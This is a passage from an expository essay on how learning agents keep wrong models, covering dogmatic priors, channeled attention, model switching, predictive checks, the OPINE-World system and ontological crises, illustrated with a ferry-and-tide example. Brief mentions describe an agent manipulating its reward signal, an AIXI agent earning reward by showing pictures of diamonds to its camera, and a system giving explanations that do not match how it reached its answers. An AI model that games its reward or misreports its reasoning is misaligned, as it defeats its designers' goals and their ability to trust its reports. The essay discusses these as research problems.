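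The firm could find its error by varying *x*. But near a settled belief, a small variation teaches it very little, and any agent that discounts the future at all eventually learns too little from experimenting to justify continuing. Kaji and colleagues proved that a firm whose initial belief is concentrated close enough to such an equilibrium stays near it with probability as close to one as desired. They also proved that if almost all values of α and β meet certain regularity conditions, the agent ends up with a wrong β with probability one. Their companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), covers short-sighted agents and simple rules of thumb.

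The second result is weaker than it sounds, since a wrong β may be only slightly wrong. But it clearly separates the performance standard from the understanding standard. The agent makes no mistake by the performance standard, yet it knows in advance that its strategy won't reveal the truth. It follows that strategy because every strategy that would reveal the truth has a lower expected reward.

A larger hypothesis class doesn't guarantee a way out either. AIXI is a theoretical agent, far too demanding to run, that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that it can still hold on to a false belief indefinitely. Let ξ be AIXI's usual mixture of environments, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let π be any policy that a computer can follow, such as staying in port. They define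 an extra environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives it zero reward for ever once it departs from π. The "dogmatic prior" combines the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same observations, so what it observes cannot change the odds it assigns to each. With ε = 0.01, it remains 99% sure that any departure from π leads to permanent ruin. It therefore values departing at 0.0099 at most, and follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

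Leike and Hutter built this prior to cause problems, and no sensible designer would choose it. But the theorem rules out any guarantee based only on the breadth of the hypothesis class. Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration or optimism, so that the agent tests actions that its prior predicts will turn out badly, though some of those predictions will be correct.

Exploration can give an agent more data, but it can't add a hypothesis the agent lacks. Under posterior sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the probabilities it currently assigns and acts as if that hypothesis were true. This keeps the agent experimenting, but *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) shows that if such an agent is misspecified, its beliefs may settle on a correct model, an incorrect one, or one of several at random, or may never settle. A ferry agent that sampled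 from two hypotheses, 30% and 60%, would keep making occasional crossings, and the results would make it increasingly confident in 60%.

### Data that the agent ignores

An agent can also miss evidence it already has. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) studies agents that see the results of every option, including the ones they reject, and can look up old data freely. These agents notice only what is useful according to their model.

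Their main example is a patient deciding whether to take a cold medicine. Half of all colds clear up quickly with or without it, but the patient is certain that only 20% do so without it. A quick recovery is worth 10 and the medicine costs 2. The patient tracks recoveries with the medicine, correctly learns that the rate is 50%, and values the medicine at 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3. The patient therefore takes it for every cold and wastes 2 each time. Untreated colds, such as a friend's, would expose the mistake, but the patient sees no reason to count them.

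The same thing seems to have happened in a real business. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues discuss the economist Steven Levitt's study of a bagel seller who was also a trained economist. Levitt used the seller's own records to show that the seller chose sensible quantities but persistently poor prices. A seller who misjudges demand at the current price will find that profits differ from expectations, but a mistake about demand at some other price produces no such discrepancy.

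Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also asked which errors can persist whatever the agent's objective is, provided that the environment doesn't change. One is neglecting a predictive signal, as the tideless ferry agent neglects the gauge. Its designers could raise the penalty for lateness tenfold, or give it a different objective, without giving it a reason to compare the gauge with its crossings. Pursuing a goal is better at exposing wrong odds than a missing cause. An agent that considers only 30% and 60%, and has a reason to count late crossings carefully, will notice that half of them are late, which fits neither rate.

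This result depends on the agent assigning zero probability to the possibility it neglects. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge that even the slightest doubt would eventually lead their agent to discover its error, because they assume that it attends to anything that might prove useful. That supports the defender's earlier reply that an agent needs only a little doubt, as long as the doubt is about the tide.

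Uncertainty also helps because an agent examines the data more closely when it must work something out for itself. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which people repeatedly made predictions and received feedback. Participants who already knew some of the underlying probabilities were less likely to stop neglecting base rates, a common mistake, than those who had to learn the probabilities from experience.

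The evidence for limited attention comes from studies of people. In one cited study, many experienced radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. A computer can easily store every gauge reading, so it may overlook less, but it still has to choose which of countless possible comparisons to make.

### When agents abandon a wrong model

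All these agents work within a single model, and an agent that can replace its model has a better chance of correcting a wrong one. Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, studied an agent that repeatedly runs a statistical test on its current model and selects a new one if the test fails. If the agent adjusts its estimates slowly enough, it eventually uses one of its models "almost always". That model may be false, because a false model can also pass a test on data that the agent's own behaviour has shaped.

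Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, had the agent compare its model directly with a rival. It switches when

$$\frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{rival model})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{current model})} > \alpha$$

where α is a threshold greater than 1. A false model can survive this comparison against any rival, including the truth, if it meets two conditions. It must have a stable self-confirming equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour under which its forecasts exactly match what the agent sees. The agent must also give the beliefs behind that equilibrium an initial probability above 1/α. For a threshold of 20, that is 5%.

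Ba illustrates this with an artist whose sales average (effort + talent) × demand. The artist knows this formula, has a fixed opinion of their own talent, and estimates demand from sales. Effort *a* can be 0, 1 or 2 and costs *a*(*a* + 0.5). True talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1.

Suppose an artist's sales average (effort + talent) × demand, where talent is 1 and demand is 2. If the artist believes their talent is 2, they blame disappointing sales on weak demand and make less effort. At zero effort, sales average (0 + 1) × 2 = 2, which the artist explains as (0 + 2) × 1. Zero effort would be best if demand were 1, so the artist stays there, sees the average sales they expect, and earns 0.5 less per period than is possible.

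An artist who underestimates their talent as 0 cannot settle like this. At effort 1, the artist sees sales of 4 and infers a demand of 4, so they raise their effort to 2. At effort 2, they see sales of 6 and infer a demand of 3, so they go back to effort 1. Because the error keeps changing the artist's effort, they keep seeing results that no single level of demand can explain, and they eventually switch to the correct model, however high the threshold.

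The ferry agent's error is more like the overconfident artist's. Suppose the agent that considers 30% and 60% has a threshold of 20. It would need over 110 crossings on average to switch to a rival with the correct rate of 50%. It would switch to a rival that uses the tide gauge after about nine, because that rival predicts much better. But half the time the agent has stopped sailing by its third crossing, too early to switch to either rival, and in port all the models predict the same thing. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba found the same pattern among investors. Extreme optimists trade stocks and gradually learn that they are wrong, but extreme pessimists never do because they stay out of the market.

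According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), a misspecified model never persists against a correct one when the data do not depend on what the agent does, because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows in proportion to the number of observations. If the ferry agent could watch other boats from the quay, it would eventually switch to the model that includes the tide, even if it never sailed again.

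Ba found that a low threshold for switching models makes it easier for an agent to leave a false model, but also easier to abandon a true one after a run of bad luck. If the number of rival models has no limit, the agent may abandon even the true model, because some rival will happen to fit the noise.

An agent could instead keep its models and hedge against the chance that they are all wrong. In Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, the agent hedges less when one of its models explains past observations well. This is sensible in general, but it would not help in port, where the tideless model already explains everything the agent observes.

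### When reward selects the model

An agent doesn't need to compare models itself if an outside process favours the ones that lead to higher payoffs. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) studied a population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to actions with higher payoffs spread. A few agents then adopt an expanded model, which includes hypotheses the others lack. This resembles a developer training many agents and keeping those with the highest scores, so it fairly tests the view that selecting for performance is enough to expose a wrong model.

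The expanded model can spread because it fits the data better and leads to better actions. Even if it performs no better than the old model, it can help indirectly. Agents who use it may act differently, and everyone else may learn from the resulting data that another action works better.

But a model that fits better can also earn less. Suppose there is no tide and 45% of crossings are late, so sailing is worth +0.1. Agents that consider only a rate of 30% will sail. Agents that also consider 55% will find that it fits better, with a divergence of 0.020 nats against 0.050 for 30%. They will expect to lose 0.1 per crossing, so they will stay in port. Their beliefs are closer to the truth, but they earn nothing, and selection by reward removes them. Fudenberg and Lanzani also proved that a self-confirming equilibrium resists every expansion of the model, since no new hypothesis can explain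 the equilibrium data better.

Agents with false models can do even better when they compete with others. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) describes newcomers with an "illusion of control" who do better than well-informed rivals. Because the rivals respond rationally to the newcomers' behaviour, the newcomers gain a first-mover advantage.

### What separates the two sets of results

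These results don't contradict one another, because they describe agents in different circumstances. Applied to the ferry, the conditions are:

| | A wrong model tends to fall | A wrong model can last |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Other boats keep sailing and the agent sees how they do | The agent sees only its own crossings and has stopped making them |
| Attention | The agent compares lateness with the gauge | It records only what its model counts as useful |
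| Rivals | It has a model with a tide to compare | It has only other tideless models |
| Selection by reward | The better theory leads to better-paid actions | The better theory leads to worse-paid actions |

The first condition somewhat supports separating modelling from acting. A predictor that learns from the whole harbour's records still gets data when sailing looks unprofitable. Kaji and colleagues likewise say that outside data, compulsory experiments or natural variation could change their conclusion. A defender of the performance standard can get a similar benefit by giving the agent many different goals, some of which will make it sail when it would otherwise stay in port. Scoring the agent's forecasts as well as its crossings would help with attention.

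None of these measures guarantees that anyone will propose the tide. The AI researcher David Krueger has suggested that capable systems tend to fill such gaps themselves. According to this "convergent rationality thesis", becoming more capable tends to make a system more rational. Krueger would call an agent with a very restricted hypothesis class goal-directed but perhaps not very rational. If the thesis is right, such an agent would, given enough computing power and experience, tend to widen the range of hypotheses it can in effect consider, perhaps by drawing on resources around it and eventually by modifying itself. Krueger thinks the thesis is still too loosely stated to accept or reject outright.

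In the theorems, computing power alone can't bring this about, because an agent that applies Bayes' rule perfectly to the 30% and 60% hypotheses would reach the same conclusion at any speed. But the theorems assume a fixed list of hypotheses, and a large neural network has no such list. Training changes what the network can represent, so a system that needed to forecast crossings in many harbours might form something like the idea of a tide without anyone programming it in. One argument for the thesis is that on complex enough tasks, the simplest way to do well may be to reason more generally. That makes the thesis plausible for systems that face varied tasks and keep learning, but much less plausible for one that has settled into a routine that works well enough. Krueger also accepts that a system could be extremely competent, even superhuman, while its hypothesis class remained restricted.

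## How an agent can check its model from the inside

If an agent has records, it can test its model against them instead of waiting for errors to show up in its reward. Suppose the operator orders the ferry to sail in every slot, so the agent cannot stop collecting data. Its log now holds 1,000 crossings, 500 of them late, but its model still considers only two lateness rates, 30% and 60%.

### Comparing the hypotheses it already has

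The most familiar test compares how well the log supports each hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives odds of about 10<sup>29</sup> to 1 in favour of 60%. Both rates are false, but 60% is less wrong, so Berk's theorem would lead one to expect this result.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, compare a statistician using a Bayesian program to an employer who cannot fully supervise an employee. The program learns only by Bayes' rule and assigns probability 1 to one of its hypotheses being exactly true, but the statistician who wrote the hypotheses knows they are approximations. The program even assigns zero probability to ever seeing data that would leave it stuck on a falsehood, so any doubt about the whole set of hypotheses has to come from outside its calculation.

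Comparing hypotheses works well when a good one is on the list, but even then the odds can depend on details that hardly matter otherwise. Suppose one version of a model treats all lateness rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and another does the same for rates from 40% to 60% and rules out the rest. After 1,000 crossings with 500 late, both versions give almost identical estimates of the rate. But the second version's odds over any rival model are five times higher, because its initial probability was concentrated in a fifth of the range.

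### Comparing the log with what the model would produce

Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, argued that science needs two kinds of inference. Estimation takes a model for granted and works out its unknown quantities. Criticism asks whether the data look like data the model would produce. Box had introduced this division in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). If *A* stands for the model's assumptions, θ for its unknown quantities and *y* for the data, the model splits into two factors:

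$$p(y, \theta \mid A) = p(\theta \mid y, A)\; p(y \mid A)$$

The first factor is the agent's belief about θ after seeing the data, and it contains no information about whether the model is adequate. The second is the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible dataset before the agent sees any data.

In Box's example, an experimenter expects a success rate of about 20%, with the confidence that 20 earlier trials would justify, and then runs ten trials. Three successes have a predictive probability of 17%, which is unremarkable. Eight or more have a probability of only 0.1%, so they would cast doubt on the model. Estimation alone would hide the conflict between the model and the data, because after eight successes the experimenter's estimate would be 40%, a compromise between the expected 20% and the observed 80%. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation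 and Model Criticism*, therefore recommend relying on such estimates only if predictive checks have failed to discredit the model.

For the ferry, the 60% model predicts 600 late crossings in 1,000, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 15.5$$

The actual count of 500 late crossings is 6.5 standard deviations below the model's prediction. If the model were true, a log with so few would occur about once in ten billion attempts. The check therefore rejects the hypothesis that the comparison had just favoured by 10<sup>29</sup> to 1.

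More complicated models require simulation. The usual method is the posterior predictive check, which the lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks* trace to a 1984 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. The agent fits its model to the log, uses the fitted model to generate many artificial logs, and calculates the same summary *T* for each. It then finds

$$\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\big)$$

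where *y* is the real log and *y*<sup>rep</sup> an artificial one. A value close to 0 or 1 means that the real log is unusual by the model's own standards.

A predictive check does not need a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of Newtonian physics around 1900, when the orbit of Mercury and several other anomalies showed that something was wrong before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. The agents in Ba's work, by contrast, could leave a false model only for a rival they already had. A failed check also gives an agent a reason to look for a new model without first calculating how much it would gain from one, a step that no agent could justify according to van Hoek's regress argument.

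### What a passing model can hide

If the agent responds by adding a 50% rate of late crossings to its model, the new model predicts 500 late crossings, exactly the number in the log. The model passes the check even though it still leaves out the tide.

An agent that estimates the rate from the log would always get this result, because it would pick the rate that matches the total. *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) reports that some statisticians dislike posterior predictive checks for "using the data twice" and so having little power to detect errors. Gelman replies that such a pass concerns a feature of the data that the model fits almost automatically. This defence is reasonable, but it means the agent has to choose a summary that its fitting did not guarantee, because a pass is good evidence only if a seriously wrong model would probably have failed.

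The agent can run such a test by sorting the log by tide, provided the log records it. In the 500 strong-tide slots, the 50% model predicts 250 late crossings with a standard deviation of 11.2. The log contains 450, almost 18 standard deviations more than the model predicts.

Even if the log doesn't record the tide, the order of the crossings can sometimes reveal the model's error. If each tide lasts for two slots, as in the earlier example about memory, about 410 of the 500 pairs of crossings will have matching outcomes, compared with the 250 that the 50% model predicts. The agent would learn that something persists from one slot to the next, but not that it is the water. If the tide instead varied independently from slot to slot, the outcomes would look exactly like a series of coin tosses, and no test of them alone could reveal the error.

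Gelman and Shalizi's own research shows how a failed check can point towards a better model. They had modelled American voting as if income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so they let the effect vary by state and found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. However, the survey already recorded income and state, and experienced researchers chose which graphs to draw, which an agent working alone would have to do itself.

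An agent's objective can help it decide which parts of its model to check first. Gelman and Shalizi recommend testing for errors that would undermine the particular conclusions a researcher wants to draw. By that rule, a ferry agent should check its forecasts of lateness before its forecasts of gulls. So even an agent built to criticise its model needs some idea of what the model is for.

### The cost of revising too readily

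An agent that tries many summaries will find problems that aren't there. Box remarks that people can see some pattern in almost any set of facts, and cites the King of Hearts in *Alice in Wonderland*, who reads a nonsense poem as evidence against the Knave. Suppose the ferry's log has 100 columns unrelated to lateness, and the agent raises an alarm whenever a column shows a pattern so strong that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The agent will raise five false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one is over 99%.

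If the agent lowers the threshold to 0.05%, the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%. The tide would still stand out, but the agent would miss weaker causes. Alternatively, it could search for patterns in one half of the log and test them on the other.

Accepting a false pattern makes the agent's estimates worse because each new variable divides the data into smaller groups. Ten irrelevant yes-or-no variables would divide the log into 1,024 groups, with less than one crossing in each on average. The agent could then estimate almost nothing, even if its model also included the tide.

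Checks also flag errors that are real but trivial. If the true lateness rate were 51%, the 50% model would typically be off by 0.6 standard deviations after 1,000 crossings and by 20 after a million. But the value of sailing would differ from the model's estimate by only 0.02 per slot. Gelman and Shalizi point out that enough data will reject any model used in social science. They think a check should show how a model fails, so that a researcher can judge whether the failure matters.

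### Possibilities the agent cannot name

An agent checks its model by looking for failures in data it already has. To prepare for surprises, it can also add a catch-all hypothesis, whose only claim is that the others are all false. The catch-all is difficult to use because Bayes' rule requires the agent to assign a probability to each possible log under it.

Suppose the agent gives 1% probability to a catch-all under which every sequence of late and punctual crossings is equally likely, and splits the rest equally between the 30% and 60% hypotheses. After the 1,000 crossings, the catch-all is about 15 million times as probable as the 60% hypothesis. It has worked as an alarm, but it now holds almost all the agent's probability and doesn't help the agent decide when to sail. Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding such a hypothesis is generally not a small correction, even if someone can calculate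 its predictions.

The same catch-all could never reveal an error in the 50% model. A series of fair coin tosses also makes every sequence equally likely, so the two hypotheses make identical predictions and their odds never change. The agent could choose a catch-all that makes different predictions, but it would have to guess what those predictions should be.

An agent that allows for surprises must also decide how much they matter. Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents that expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine. In their model, an agent's choices reveal how likely it considers such a discovery and what utility it attaches to consequences that may not exist. For example, an agent that pays for a spare crew with no particular emergency in mind is acting on such beliefs. The model represents those beliefs consistently but doesn't show whether they are sensible.

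Once the agent has a new idea, it needs a rule for fitting the idea into its beliefs. The best-known rule, from *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013), preserves the ratios between old probabilities, as described earlier. The working-paper version distinguishes discoveries of new actions and new consequences, which enlarge the agent's world, from new links between actions and consequences the agent already knew about. When the agent discovers a new link, it assigns some probability to an event it had considered impossible.

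The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject any general rule of this conservative kind. According to a review, *Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, Beyond Uncertainty*, they think a new idea may affect all of an agent's probabilities. In the ferry example, suppose the gauge reads high this morning and the tideless agent thinks the crossing is equally likely to be late or punctual. It then realizes that the gauge might matter, sorts its old log, and finds that 450 of the 500 crossings with a high reading were late. It should now put the probability of lateness at 90%, although it has made no new observation. Preserving the old ratio would keep that probability at 50%.

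A defender of the rule can divide this episode into two steps. First the new idea leaves the ratio unchanged, and then the agent changes it by re-examining old evidence. The rule still holds on this account, but all the useful revision happens in the second step.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) start from the puzzle that new ideas always take an agent by surprise, yet agents seem to learn which situations are likely to produce them. They propose that the agent describe the contingencies it knows about in as much detail as it can, while accepting that this description may not settle what each action will lead to. The agent also adds a subjective catch-all for contingencies it hasn't thought of. A ferry agent could reasonably give that catch-all more weight in an unfamiliar harbour than in one where its models have worked for years.

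In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, the philosopher Chloé de Canson argues that ordinary Bayesianism needs no amendment. De Canson holds that the usual argument against catch-alls fails, and that awareness always grows by splitting existing possibilities, as in the tide example. But even if Bayesianism can represent such a discovery, the agent still has to find the distinction that splits them.

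### Revising beliefs in a fixed language

Computer scientists and philosophers have studied a different problem under the name "belief revision". Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, survey the field, whose standard theory dates from 1985 and takes its name, AGM, from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The agent's beliefs are sentences in a given language, together with everything that follows from them. Expansion adds a sentence, contraction removes one, and revision adds a sentence while keeping the whole set consistent. If *K* is the set of beliefs and α the new sentence, then

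$$K * \alpha = (K - \neg\alpha) + \alpha$$

The agent first removes whatever implies that α is false, and then adds α. In one of the survey's examples, someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú and that the two are compatriots. On learning that Massaguassú is in Brazil, they must give up at least one belief. The theory requires them to keep as many of the others as possible, but gives little guidance on how to rank beliefs by importance.

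This kind of revision would not help the tideless ferry agent. Its language has no word for the tide, so it cannot add or remove sentences about the tide. Nothing prompts it to revise either, because a 50% forecast contradicts neither a late crossing nor a punctual one. The theory also assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Even for finite sets of beliefs, revision is so hard to compute in the worst case that practical systems often must approximate it.

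### An agent smaller than its world

If an agent is part of the world it models, its designer cannot avoid these difficulties by giving it a hypothesis class so large that it must contain the truth. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains why by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside her environment, so she is smaller than it. An exact model of that environment would have to include Emmy, and therefore her model, in full detail, which she cannot fit inside her head.

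Self-reference creates a further obstacle. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately take a different route. No map can be correct, however much memory the mapmaker has. The port that published lateness forecasts faced the same problem when the harbourmaster made each forecast false by responding to it.

Bayesian learning keeps one useful guarantee even when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. If predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, an agent that starts with a probability of *P*(*h*) for a hypothesis *h* never scores worse than *h* by more than ln(1/*P*(*h*)) in total. For a hypothesis that starts at one in a thousand, the limit is 6.9 nats, however many observations the agent makes. The agent will therefore predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis.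 But the guarantee doesn't prevent it from being overconfident, switching between hypotheses forever, or misidentifying hidden variables and causes, all of which an agent needs to avoid when it must act in new circumstances.

The argument rules out a complete model of the world, but not an adequate rough one. A ferry agent does not need to model its own circuits to learn that 90% of crossings in strong tides run late. But it cannot assume that its list of rough models includes a good one, so it has to keep checking for as long as it operates.

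### A system that looks for missing variables

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) presents a system that uses inconsistent results to find where its model is incomplete. The system plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games without instructions. It sees only pixels and rewards, and has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and how to win.

The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. If an action appears to have two different effects, the system's description of the state is probably leaving something out. In the paper's example, the system tells a player to move right ten times, but the player moves only six times and stays still the other four. The system looks for a difference between the six cases and the four, rather than concluding that the action works 60% of the time. The difference is that a wall blocked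 the player in those four cases.

The system repeats four steps:

1. It divides the screen into objects, assigns each a type, and matches them with the objects on the previous screen.
2. It counts the effects of each action on each type of object in each context, and writes notes in ordinary language about possible rules and unanswered questions.
3. A language model writes a Python program that simulates the game. The program must reproduce every change recorded so far, and any failure becomes a counterexample for the next version.
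4. If the program passes and shows a way to win, the system can follow that plan until a prediction fails. Otherwise it experiments, with guidance towards effects that it has rarely observed or that remain inconsistent.

The system measures inconsistency with entropy, scaled so that 1 means the effects are evenly spread and lower values mean they are more consistent. It also adds one imaginary observation of each effect to avoid overconfidence. If the system has seen only these two effects, six moves and four failures score 0.98. Separating the cases by whether there is a wall reduces the average score to 0.59, and it would fall further as consistent cases accumulated. The system accepts a distinction like this if it lowers the score by at least 0.05 and produces at least one group of three or more cases in which 95% have the same effect.

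The counts show where a variable is missing, but not what it is. The system tries some standard candidates, such as the types of neighbouring objects, and the language model can define others in code. In Deutsch's terms, the language model makes conjectures, and the system criticises them by checking them against the records. The system can find hidden variables only if they can be inferred from the screen or the history of play.

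OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score, a measure of efficiency relative to human players, from 1.5% to 78.4% and completed 20 of the 25 public games. With GPT-5.5, it raised the score from 0.5% to 84.3% and completed 21. When Courtis and colleagues removed the counts of effects from the Claude version, its score fell to 58.2% and it completed 12 games. The counts therefore add about 20 points, and the rest of the system accounts for most of the improvement.

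The counts helped mainly by leading the system to evidence it would otherwise have missed. In nine games where the full and reduced versions reached different levels, the full version observed 920 distinct effects and the reduced version observed 449. Both could model nearly all the effects they saw. In one game, the reduced version kept rearranging familiar pieces without finding the interaction it needed. Random exploration did not provide the same benefit as the counts. After 400 actions per game, a version that replaced 10% of its planned action sequences with random exploration scored 39%, compared with 53% for the reduced version and 66% for the full one.

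These results support part of the case for the understanding standard. Courtis and colleagues note that pursuing a goal can expose errors in the model, because a failed plan is a counterexample. But a plan will never include a mechanism that the model cannot represent, so they also gave the system a reason to explore that does not depend on reward. The system did better at winning as a result, and a supporter of the performance standard would say that this improvement is what justifies the design. In one game, though, the extra exploration led the system to use actions investigating something that had nothing to do with winning.

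The method depends heavily on the games being deterministic, as Courtis and colleagues acknowledge. In the harbour, one crossing in ten goes against the forecast even when the agent knows the tide. OPINE-World would treat these exceptions as signs of another missing variable and could keep searching indefinitely. Its 95% requirement would also reject the tide, which predicts only 90% of outcomes correctly. However, it has a separate test, with a 90% threshold, for variables that the language model defines. A version for uncertain worlds would need to forecast probabilities and decide how much variation to leave unexplained.

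## What happens to a goal when the model changes

When the ferry agent adds the tide to its model, the meaning of its goal doesn't change, because a crossing is late or on time regardless of the cause. Other revisions remove the things that a goal refers to. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics, and its designers want it to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which they define by how the atoms there move. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model. Its predictions improve, but it can no longer tell which predicted outcomes are good.

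*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses this example to introduce the ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world. If designers write a utility function over the states of one ontology and the agent switches to another, the function may be undefined for every state in the new one. The agent then has to repair the function before it can plan.

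An agent avoids the crisis if its ontology never changes, but de Blanc considers such an agent weak. An agent also avoids it if its goal refers only to its own inputs. AIXI, for example, maximises the numbers arriving on its reward channel, and that channel stays the same whatever theory the agent uses to explain it. De Blanc still wants agents with goals about the outside world, because that is what their builders care about. A reward signal is only a proxy for that world, and an agent may manipulate the system that produces the signal.

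### Translating a goal

De Blanc's method is to find a map from each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over several old states. The agent then values each new state at the average utility of the corresponding old states, weighted by probability. The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states.

To find φ, the method also looks for a map ψ in the other direction and asks how well each model can stand in for the other. Let *T<sup>x</sup>* be the table of probabilities for the next state after action *x*, and *A* the table of probabilities for what the agent will observe in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The method chooses the maps that minimise

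$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

where *D* is relative entropy, added up over the starting states. The first term is small if the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back without losing much accuracy.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

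De Blanc ran a simple search for the map φ ten times. The best map sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It sends the new middle square to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The old goal gave the right end a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The translated goal does the same for the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

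Other goals give less reassuring results. Suppose the agent wanted to stand on the third square of four. The map gives the new middle square a utility of 0.496 and the new fourth square a utility of 1, so the agent will go to the fourth. That is right if the designers meant "next to the right end" and wrong if they meant "two steps from the left end". Both phrases described the same square in the old corridor, so the old goal doesn't determine which one they meant.

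Sometimes a new square's value depends on which map the search finds. If the old second square was worth 10 and the old third −10, the new middle square is worth 5.03 − 4.96 = +0.07. The corridor is symmetrical, so the mirror image of this map fits equally well, but it makes the middle square worth −0.07. An agent choosing between the middle square and an end worth 0 would choose the middle under the first map and the end under the second. The search also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change would improve.

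De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It covers only models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large models, and does not deal with new sensors or continuous models. De Blanc also suggests that programmers could translate the goal into a family of ontologies before switching the agent on. This would prevent a crisis within that family, but the programmers would have to foresee which ontologies to include, and the most useful new theories are often unforeseen.

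### A goal of making diamonds

Ontology identification is the problem of locating, in an agent's model, the things its goal refers to. Researchers study it with a goal that seems perfectly clear, so that vagueness can't easily explain these difficulties. Their imaginary agent has unlimited computing power and tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms.

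AIXI in its standard form can't pursue a goal about diamonds, because its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its inputs, and there is no general rule for finding carbon inside an arbitrary program. If the designers rewarded it for camera images of diamonds, it could get the reward by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

Suppose the designers instead allow only hypotheses that describe universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have done in 1900. They can now write a function that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. But none of these hypotheses describes the real universe. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest available explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent will then try to make diamonds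 in the universe that contains this computer.

Allowing quantum hypotheses is not enough to fix this if the utility function still counts only indivisible carbon atoms. If the agent gives a probability of one in a billion to a classical universe, it will prefer a plan that would make a single diamond in that universe to one that would fill the real world with diamonds. The first plan has an expected value of a billionth of a diamond, while the second is worth nothing to the agent because carbon atoms in the real world consist of smaller parts.

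A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and keep pursuing its goal. Nobody has a general formula for this step, which can involve a judgement about values. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. People face a similar question when they learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of those parts. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives an example closer to present AI. Designers train a system to value "transparency", which they understand as explaining its reasoning clearly. If the system can produce clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers, "transparency" now has two possible meanings, which the training did not distinguish.

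The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model, and its definition of a programmer may also refer to atoms. The programmers could instead inspect the model and point to the diamonds themselves, which would be easiest with the human-audited world models described earlier. They would have to do this again after every major revision. Such revisions could come long before any new physics, since an agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

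### Concepts that survive a new model

An agent would not need to repair its goal if the concepts in it were sure to have a counterpart in any good successor model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when this is so. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, as the tide might explain late crossings. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. The first agent's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

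- Mediation: once the variable is known, neither part of the world carries any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine the variable.

If both hold, the variable is a function of any latent variables the second agent uses, provided they also account for the whole connection between the two parts. No weaker conditions would guarantee this. For example, the second agent could use its complete record of the first part as its latent variable, and the first agent's variable would then have to be recoverable from that part alone.

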